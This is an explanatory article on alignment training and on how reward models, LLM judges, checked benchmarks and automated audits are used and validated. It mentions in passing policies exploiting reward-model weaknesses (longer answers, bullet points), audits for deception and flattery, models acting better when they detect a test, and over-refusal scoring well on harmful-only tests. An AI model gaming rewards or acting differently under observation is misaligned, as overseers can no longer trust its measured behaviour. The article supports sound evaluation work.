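# Automatic metrics and human evaluation in the development of alignment algorithms

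## Alignment algorithms, automatic metrics and the cost of human ratings

An alignment algorithm is a training or selection method for making a language model behave as people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best known; direct preference optimisation (DPO) and best-of-n sampling are common alternatives. None of these methods includes a measure of its own success. The people who read a response decide whether it is helpful, but a developer comparing two hundred versions of a model cannot wait for people to read the output of all of them. Developers therefore make most day-to-day decisions with automatic metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates as a substitute for human judgement. Anyone who trains a model, or assesses someone else's claim to have trained a good one, needs to know how far to rely on those scores and when people still have to judge.

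### From a base model to an aligned one

Alignment training starts from a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then moves off topic to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had alignment training, answers in two sentences and stops.

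The first step towards that behaviour is supervised fine-tuning. People, or now often stronger models, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them token by token. For Meta's chat model, Llama 2-Chat, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*LLAMA 2*, 2023) stopped after collecting 27,540 such answers. They had compared 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. They moved the annotation effort to preference data, which also has the advantage that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

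Preference data consists of comparisons. Each of Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these comparisons. They serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training pushes down the following loss, where y⁺ is the response that the annotator chose, y⁻ the one that the annotator rejected, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

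−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. After training, the reward model can score responses that no person has seen, which makes it useful as both a training signal and a metric.

In RLHF, the model in training (the policy) generates responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity that Touvron and colleagues maximised has two parts:

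r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second part is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The penalty steadies training and makes it harder for the policy to drift towards responses that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

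DPO drops the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs, but trains the policy on them directly, with the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here the change in a response's probability since the start of training replaces the reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses language models to simulate crowdworkers, sets n at 1,024. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Many current recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, and the result is the reward.

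### Why one method means many variants

Every step above leaves choices to make, including the learning rate, β, n, the mix of training data, the random seed and when to stop. Deciding when to stop can itself involve many candidates, because a single run produces a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model), any of which could be the final one. Theory gives little help with these choices. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says in a passage that Lambert reproduces that the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, particularly for reinforcement learning, so finding good settings for each base model takes several experiments.

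For the supervised stage of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They then ran a sweep for DPO, followed by the reinforcement learning runs. These were only the final runs, and Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last few. The Tülu 3 team ran something like thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models before arriving at its final version. Not all of those were candidates for release, but each ended in a decision to keep or drop a change, and somebody needed a number to base that decision on.

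### Human evaluation and its substitutes

In a human evaluation, raters read responses and either score each one on a scale or pick the better of two. For pairs, the usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer a model's response to a fixed reference model's. Raters often disagree, so careful evaluators collect several ratings of each item, which multiplies the cost.

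Several kinds of automatic metrics can substitute for human ratings. Overlap metrics count the words that a response shares with a human-written reference answer. Some benchmarks check final answers against a key or run the model's code against tests, then report the share correct. A reward model gives each response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. Classifiers detect one property, such as toxic language. In an automated audit, one model writes scenarios to test another, and the same model or a third grades the resulting conversation.

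Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM had already made the case for such scores in machine translation in *BLEU* (2002), which introduced the metric of that name, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". They argued that human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, and that the labour could not be reused, since a changed system needed fresh ratings. Developers change their systems every day and need to know quickly which changes to keep. Papineni and colleagues thought this bottleneck was holding back many research ideas. BLEU counts how many of a system's word sequences, from single words to runs of four, also occur in reference translations by people, and it marks down translations that are too short. They proposed it as a substitute for skilled human judges when evaluation has to be quick or frequent.

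The argument for BLEU applies almost unchanged to alignment, but BLEU itself is poorly suited to it because it measures word overlap with a reference. Two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, while two good answers to a request for a poem may share almost none, so overlap is weak evidence of an answer's quality. Developers of chat models therefore turned to reward models and LLM judges, which need no reference answer. Because good answers can differ so much, it is also harder to determine whether these metrics track human opinion than it was for BLEU.

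### What the ratings cost

Dubois and colleagues spent $242 per model on human evaluation, using 805 instructions and Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers who earned a median wage of $21 an hour. That is about 30 cents a comparison, or a little over 50 seconds of work if wages were the only expense. Their automatic evaluator, a pool of prompted language models, cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, or just under $10 a model. At these rates, a developer comparing 200 variants would pay about $48,400 for human ratings and about $1,900 for automatic ones.

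Neither sum pays for enough ratings to measure a win rate very precisely. With 805 comparisons, the standard error on a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points. It would take far more ratings to distinguish two variants that differ by one point, and most small changes to a training recipe shift the win rate by about that much or less.

The gap is wider in prices from 2026. Lambert puts one item of human preference data at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, against less than a cent for feedback from a language model. The human range covers preference data in general, and a doctor's or lawyer's judgements would presumably be priced at the top of that range or above it. The language model figure is for GPT-4o, now an old model, and a current model that reasons at length before each verdict can cost more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses a similar example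 as motivation. Judging 10,000 responses costs $50,000 per round of development with humans at $5 per judgement, and $100 with an LLM judge at one cent per judgement. These prices are illustrative, not measured, but the $5 falls within Lambert's range for human data.

| Price per comparison | Source of the price | One model, 805 comparisons | 200 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30, crowdworkers, 2023 | Dubois and colleagues | $242 | $48,400 |
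| $0.012, automatic, 2023 | Dubois and colleagues | about $10 | about $1,900 |
| $1, human, 2026 | Lambert | $805 | $161,000 |
| $10, human, 2026 | Lambert | $8,050 | $1,610,000 |
| $0.01, language model, 2026 | Lambert | about $8 | about $1,600 |

The costs in the table are probably enough to keep a university group from using human ratings. Money is less obviously the obstacle for a large laboratory. The four supervised runs in the Olmo 3 sweep used roughly 36,900 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, they would have cost about $74,000, which is more than the 2023 crowdworkers would have charged to rate all 200 variants, though less than raters would charge at 2026 prices.

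Delay is the stronger of the two arguments for automatic metrics, as it was in 2002. Developers compare 200 variants in batches, using the results of each batch to decide what to try next, so if each batch takes a week to rate, twenty batches take nearly five months. After those 36-hour runs, the Olmo team needed about 12 hours to evaluate, merge and confirm the checkpoint. Human data takes longer to arrive. Lambert describes contracts for preference data that deliver in weekly batches over six weeks, and labelling in mathematics or programming that customers must book weeks ahead.

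The arithmetic doesn't account for whether a cheap comparison is as useful as an expensive one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while preference data from language models has little noise but a lot of bias. If the same holds for evaluation, and there is no obvious reason why it should not, then paying for more ratings will average out the noise but leave the bias. For example, collecting more comparisons from a judge with a fixed preference for long answers won't remove that preference.

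### Llama 2's evaluation practice

The Llama 2 report describes how Meta combined automatic metrics with human ratings. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, with several variants at each round. To choose among the variants, Touvron and colleagues first looked at how much the score from their latest reward models had improved. They did this to save money and speed up iteration. Human raters later validated the major versions.

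To check the reward scores against human judgment, they collected a test set of prompts on helpfulness and safety and asked three annotators to rate the quality of the answers on a 7-point scale. Higher reward scores went with higher human ratings, and they judged the reward models well calibrated overall. The check was worthwhile because the models were trained only on pairs of responses. This training depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't guarantee that a given score reflects the same quality on different prompts.

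Meta was also training against the reward model, which put its scores at risk from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As a safeguard, Touvron and colleagues also scored the models with a second, more general reward model that they had trained on public preference data. Aawarning sign would have been the first score continuing to rise while the second fell. They saw no such divergence, and suggested that updating the model in successive rounds may have helped prevent it. They also had each new version and its predecessor answer prompts in the next round of annotation, which gave them a human comparison at no extra cost.

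Meta's reward model could still favour its own chat model, so Meta also used GPT-4 to judge the comparison with ChatGPT and randomised the order of the two responses. By the reward models' scores, Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

The human evaluation used about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. The win rate was 60-odd percent with GPT-4 as the judge, but the prompt sets were different, so the difference is not a clean measure of GPT-4's error. Still, the lead shrank each time the evaluator was further removed from the training process, and a reader who had seen only the reward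 scores would have overestimated the model.

The human result also has weaknesses, which Touvron and colleagues acknowledge. They measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, with lower values for models close in quality, such as Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT, and higher values for pairs with a clear winner. The prompt set contained no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters judged only the last response in conversations of several turns. Touvron and colleagues also warn that other prompts or instructions to the raters could have given different results.

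The reward model was also less reliable when two responses were close in quality. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they had marked one response as significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. This matters because Meta used the model to compare variants from the same round of development, which tend to resemble one another. Averaging over many prompts makes the comparison considerably more reliable, but only if the errors do not all favor the same variant.

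The third RLHF version was better overall than the second but worse at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues noticed the decline in rhyming through qualitative analysis of the model's output, not through automatic metrics or human ratings. They responded by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

### Open model reports since 2025

In recent reports, developers of open models put much more weight on benchmarks with an answer key. This is partly because mathematics, code and reasoning, which Meta's human evaluation left out, are now central to what developers train for, and a program can check the answers.

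*Olmo 3* shows the method in detail by comparing five candidate data mixes for midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected material. Midtraining comes before alignment training but involves the same problem of selection. For each mix, the team trained a model on 100 billion tokens, scored it on a suite of benchmarks, then fine-tuned it on instructions and scored it again. The average score before fine-tuning rose from 49.7 in the first round to 50.7 in the third and 53.1 in the fifth. After fine-tuning, the averages were 35.2, 35.3 and 37.3. The gain between the first and third rounds therefore shrank from 1.0 point to 0.1 after fine-tuning, which is a good reason to measure at both points.

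Averaging benchmarks also requires a judgement about how much each one matters. The Olmo team tried a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning, which scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 57.3 for the balanced mix they finally chose. But it scored only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, against 77.4 for the balanced mix. With different weights on the benchmarks, the first mix would have had the higher average.

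Scores based on an answer key can also be misleading. In one experiment, the team left the special markers of a chat format in some of the training data, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. This was mainly because the model had started to include the markers in its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer parse. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

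Questions from fixed public benchmarks can leak into the training data, a problem that freshly written prompts mostly avoid. The Olmo team searched their midtraining data for matches and found complete validation or test sets in some of the sources. They removed the matches and also held out four benchmarks, which they did not use to make development decisions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), on a small model with a fully auditable training run, also lists development and held-out benchmarks separately in its base model results. In 2023, Meta's main protection against fooling itself was a second reward model and a panel of raters. A held-out benchmark gives similar protection to developers who select by benchmark score, at almost no cost.

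LLM judges remain in use for open-ended chat, where there is no key, and they have practical drawbacks of their own. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, evaluated their final checkpoints against other models and also reported scores for the successive steps of post-training. They had to leave out the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that depends on an LLM judge, because the judge model was unavailable. Judged scores can also be noisy. Lambert reproduces the Olmo team's measurements of how much a score varies when they run the same model again: a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, against 0.22 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. (The noisiest of all, at 1.48, was GPQA, a set of hard science questions with a key, so the judge is not the only source of noise.)

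According to Lambert, leading commercial laboratories still depend heavily on human evaluation to assess post-training, including tests that serve two versions of a model to real users, and they also use many unpublished internal benchmarks.

People also still choose between automatic metrics. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 developers passed over checkpoints that scored higher on chat benchmarks judged by an LLM and chose one that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. They had to decide which scores measured what they wanted from the model.

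## Choosing an automatic metric for daily development

For everyday decisions, developers of chat models rely mainly on reward models, LLM judges, rule-checked benchmarks and automated audits. These metrics differ in cost and noise, and each misses failures that another would detect, so using at least two is sensible.

### Mean reward-model score

The developer takes a fixed set of prompts, samples one or more responses to each from the policy, scores every response with the reward model and averages the scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per prompt. Scoring a response takes one pass through the reward model, so the developer can repeat the measurement many times during a training run.

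The mean reward-model score has no natural unit. A reward model is trained only on pairs, so it would fit the preference data equally well if every score were 5 points higher. A mean of 2.3 is therefore uninformative on its own, but it can be compared with another policy's mean if the prompts and reward model are the same. Razin and colleagues had to put results from different reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

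Mean reward is most useful for tracking a training run and for comparing small variations of the same recipe. It won't reveal faults that the reward model doesn't penalize, such as an invented citation in an otherwise good answer. The mean can also rise while a few responses get much worse, so the lowest-scoring ones are worth reading.

### Win rate from an LLM judge

If sᵢ is 1 when the judge prefers the policy's response to the reference model's on prompt i, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, the win rate over n prompts is

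W = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. One remedy is to randomise the order, as Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. This bias then cancels out on average but still adds noise. The other remedy is to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the policy's response wins both times. Conflicting verdicts count as ties. This doubles the number of judgements, but it also shows how often the two verdicts conflict, and a high rate is a reason to distrust the judge on that kind of prompt.

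The treatment of ties can change a win rate considerably, so two published win rates are comparable only if they use the same treatment. A model with 50% wins, 40% ties and 10% losses has a win rate of 83% if ties are excluded and 70% if each tie counts as half a win. The effect is small for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT, where counting each tie as half a win would lower the win rate in human evaluation from about 53% to about 52%.

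They also have to share a reference model and a judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length so that longer answers have no unfair advantage. The reference should be about as strong as the policy, because a policy that already wins 95% of comparisons has little room to show improvement. The judge should be a fixed version of a model, since a provider can update a model without changing its name. AlpacaEval did not originally fix the version of GPT-4, so *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 report, used the same dated version for all its results.

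The best way to compute a win rate can also depend on the task. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a benchmark, HREF, with eleven kinds of task and a human-written answer to every prompt. Its developers collected human judgements on responses from 16 models, then compared several scoring methods with those judgements for each kind of task. For seven kinds, they gave the judge the human answer as well as the two responses. For brainstorming and summarisation, they left the human answer out because it did not help. For open factual questions and fact checking, they replaced the judge with a small model that measured how similar each response was to the human answer, because its scores agreed with the human judgements more often.

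Win rates suit open-ended requests, but they do not measure the size of an improvement, because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. They are also unreliable when the judge could not have answered the question itself.

### The smallest difference a win rate can detect

If the judge gives only wins and losses, each comparison is like the toss of a coin that comes up "win" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tosses has the standard error

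√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 805 prompts and p = 0.5, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, in each direction. When a developer compares two variants head to head, a result of 52% is compatible with no difference, while 54% is reasonable evidence of one. The better variant needs a true win rate of about 55% to have an 80% chance of scoring above 53.5%.

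Developers more often measure each variant against the same reference model and compare the two win rates. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points, so the win rates have to differ by about 4.9 points before the 95% interval excludes zero. The developer can reduce the standard error by subtracting one variant's result from the other's on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences, because the error from prompts that are hard for both variants cancels. If the results correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

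A developer would need about 19,600 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 51% in a head-to-head comparison. Judging the same 805 prompts again does not help much, because it does not reduce the sampling error from the choice of prompts, which is what the formula measures. The formula does not account for variation between training seeds or bias in the judge.

### Benchmarks that a program checks

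The score on a rule-checked benchmark is the share of responses that a program accepts. It can depend as much on the details of the rule as on the model. In the Tülu 3 evaluation, the program takes the last number in a response as the answer to a GSM8K problem. For MATH, a set of competition problems, it looks for the answer in three ways because models often ignored the requested format. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points over looking for a single format. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a model gets credit if any of ten attempts passes the tests, which is generous if a user sees only one attempt.

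IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A response passes only if it meets every such constraint in the prompt. The same response always gets the same score, so benchmarks of this kind are good for detecting when a new version of a model has lost a skill.

A rule-based check measures only what its rule covers, so a response can meet the word limit and still be useless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematical checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and that tests for code are always incomplete. A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test containing only harmful requests. Tülu 3's safety tests therefore include XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as questions with violent figures of speech. A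 classifier decides whether each response is a refusal, so the reliability of the XSTest score depends on the classifier's accuracy.

### Automated audits

The scores so far mostly come from single responses. Some behaviour that developers care about, such as deceiving a user to finish a task, may appear only after many turns and when the model has access to tools. Automated audits such as Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, test for such behaviour. A person writes a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then talks to the model under test for many turns, playing the user and making up the output of any tools. A judge model reads the transcript and rates it on dimensions including deception and flattery of the user. The metric is the average rating on a dimension, or the share of transcripts rated above some threshold.

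An audit can find problems that no fixed test covers, and it takes much less labour than writing and running each scenario by hand. But its scenarios are not a random sample of real use, so a 4% rate of deception in an audit does not mean that 4% of users will be deceived. The auditor also adapts to what each model does, so two models face different conversations, and small differences between their scores are hard to interpret. A model may also behave better in an audit than in real use if it detects that the situation is artificial.

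An audit that finds no faults is also weak evidence that the model has none. If a behaviour appears in none of 100 independent conversations, its true rate in such conversations could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Audits are better for finding faults that a developer can study than for ranking checkpoints that differ slightly.

### Keeping training, selection and test scores apart

A score loses much of its value as evidence once a policy has trained on it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against two reward models and periodically tested the resulting policies on general tasks, science, code and instruction following. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the average test score kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

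Developers should not evaluate a policy with the same reward they used to train it. That reward can still show that a run has broken down, but evidence of improvement has to come from another metric, such as the second reward model Meta used for Llama 2. A second reward model is a weaker check if it was trained on the same preference data as the first, because it may have learned the same errors.

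Training data can also break the separation. The Tülu 2 team found that UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset they used for DPO, included prompts from TruthfulQA, one of their evaluation benchmarks. A higher TruthfulQA score after DPO was therefore poor evidence that the model had become more truthful in general.

Even without any leak, a benchmark used to choose a variant no longer gives an unbiased estimate of how good that variant is. If a developer measures twenty equally good variants, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.3 points too high by chance, an instance of the winner's curse. The safest arrangement uses three separate sets of benchmarks: one for tuning the data and settings, one for selecting among the finished candidates, and one for a single final test of the winner.

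Tülu 3 has two of these three sets. It used one suite throughout development and kept a second, "unseen" suite for evaluating final models. Each core skill has at least one benchmark in both suites, and the prompts and scoring for the unseen tasks were designed separately. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the last stage of reinforcement learning show why keeping an unseen suite is useful.

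| Skill | Suite and benchmark | Supervised | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Development: MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics | Unseen: DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruction following | Development: IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Instruction following | Unseen: IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Coding | Development: HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
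| Coding | Unseen: BigCodeBench-Hard | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

Mathematics scores rose 12.2 points on the development benchmark and 3.1 on the unseen one. The developers concluded that they had somewhat overfitted to MATH, and they traced much of the problem to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models kept using it when not asked to. This interfered with their reasoning and caused errors in answer extraction. Coding scores fell on both suites, though the 4.1-point drop on BigCodeBench-Hard amounts to only about six of its 148 problems.

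IFEval-OOD has the same structure as IFEval but 52 new constraints. Every model that the Tülu team tested scored far lower on it, and they suspected that models with high IFEval scores had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. The lower scores alone don't prove this, because the new constraints might be harder. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they left out the synthetic training data that they had generated from invented personas. The score on IFEval, which they had used during development, fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on the unseen IFEval-OOD barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0.

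The last stage of training rewarded the model for answering math problems correctly and satisfying constraints, and the team picked the final 8B checkpoint for its scores on MATH and IFEval. This is the weakest point of the design, because the selection scores were so close to the training reward. Without the unseen suite, outsiders would have had little way to tell how much of the improvement generalized. The team also ran the unseen suite on earlier checkpoints to see which decisions had caused overfitting. This is a good use of the suite, but if they had changed the recipe in response, they would have needed a new test.

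### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers who use RLHF also have to choose a reward model, and they usually do it by accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the preferred response in pairs with a known preference. Measuring accuracy takes minutes, whereas training a policy against each candidate can take days. But the purpose of the reward model is to produce a good policy, so accuracy is useful only if it predicts how good the policy will be.

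Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test, using human votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 chat models, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 sampled responses each. The preferences came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models and vote. To test the benchmark, they used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. They sampled 16 responses from the starting model for each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models. They then put the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

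The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The starting model scored 1178, with a confidence interval of roughly ten points either way. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement, and the largest of them, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best single predictor of these scores. The outcome had almost no relation to how well a reward model reproduced the human ranking of the 20 chat models. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a ranking of whole models averages away the detail that matters in training. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Scores on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark at the time,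 correlated negatively with the outcome.

The new benchmark's overall correlation was 0.77, but with only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The authors had also examined many combinations of metric and category, which tends to make the best ones look better than they are. They note that they tested only one base model and only DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while in PPO the policy produces new ones throughout training and so has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

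Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, gave up human votes in exchange for more control. They trained ten reward models from the same base on data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. Each of the ten took a turn as the "golden" model, standing in for true human preference, while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. They then compared a policy π optimised for the substitute with a policy π* optimised for the golden model, starting from the same policy π₀. If J is the average golden reward, their measure is

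[ J(π) − J(π₀) ] / [ J(π*) − J(π₀) ]

This ratio equals 1 if the substitute gives the full possible gain and 0 if it gives none. The shortfall is the policy regret, the loss from using an imperfect reward model. Accuracy correlated with the ratio at 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.64 under PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies with quite different regret. The match between test and training prompts also mattered, and collecting more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor than spending the same annotation budget on more prompts.

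The difference between best-of-n and PPO is larger in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' results on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is not very surprising, because picking the best of 16 responses is nearly the same task as picking the best of four.

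They also trained 17 policies with PPO, each against a different reward model. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies at about the level of the DPO model. A developer who had picked the top scorer in that range would have gained almost nothing over one who picked near the bottom. (Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model over a variety of settings, which may have hidden some differences.)

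Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They had been trained either from a different model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tülu, or on a different distribution of prompts. In several of these cases the policy hardly improved. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model and data instead of downloading the finished model.

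Large developers have reported the same difficulty. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 team tested its reward model on four benchmarks and found that they ranked different reward models first. It concluded from repeated, unpublished training runs that a higher benchmark score did not reliably lead to a better policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score need not mean a better result on Arena-Hard. The reward model's size mattered more than its RewardBench score. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

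### Why accuracy can mislead

Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores. The order is enough for best-of-n sampling, which uses nothing else, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. Reinforcement learning also uses the differences between scores. A policy gradient method such as PPO raises the probability of a response roughly in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even when the order is perfect.

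Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not solve the problem, because the time depends on how well the reward model separates likely responses once all reward models are on a common scale.

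Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a strong reward model in place of human preference. They compared six other reward models. Five differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself. The sixth was perfectly accurate by construction, but its scores had been compressed so that their variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

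The negative figure is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues don't argue that accuracy is harmful. When training continued for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and could start to fall. High variance isn't useful without accuracy either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance and the lowest RewardBench score produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no ranking that ignores the policy can be right for all of them.

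The source of the test pairs also matters. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained without any of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five trained models on the public dataset, at 76%, and the least accurate on the policy's own responses, at 59%. A public benchmark would have favoured it, even though it worked poorly for training the policy. Wen and colleagues, however, found that drawing the test responses from the policy did not consistently improve the prediction. The two results may be compatible, because Wen's reward models differed only in random label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on any test set, while Razin's differed in the kind of response they were trained on. Commercial and public reward models differ in both ways, so it seems prudent to test on the policy's own responses.

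Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Shang and colleagues show that some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. If a bad response wrongly outscores a good one but still falls below the policy's average reward, training will usually still make the bad response less likely. To see how a mistake can help, suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre response than the best one. Training on the true rewards moves the policy to the mediocre response, where it can stay for a very long time. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response −1 instead, training moves the policy straight to the best one.

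From this they derived a corrected accuracy, which counts a mistake only if the rejected response outscores both the preferred response and the policy's average. They tested it on four policies and 13 reward models, again with a reward model in place of human preference. The correction usually improved the prediction, but the correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. This is discouraging because the correction uses information about the policy that public benchmarks lack.

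The two reward models in Lai and colleagues' experiment were also nearly equal in accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the one that led to the collapse scored 88.5% and the other 87.9%. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so Lai and colleagues could check whether correct verdicts rested on sound reasons. It would be unsound, for example, to prefer a kind reply to an upset user because it has bullet points. The reasons behind correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 were unsound 36.7% of the time for the model that led to the collapse and 20.1% for the other. Unsound reasons could plausibly explain the collapse, because a policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming any kinder. But a comparison of two reward models can't establish this, and a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

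### Predicting the result of training

Other work from 2026 tries to predict more closely how the trained policy will behave. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports a markedly higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. *PoEM* (2026) aims to predict the policy itself by combining policies that developers have already trained against other reward models. In one test, it combined five policies trained against smaller reward models to predict the policy for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The combination achieved the full reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the policy trained with reinforcement learning than a second training run was.

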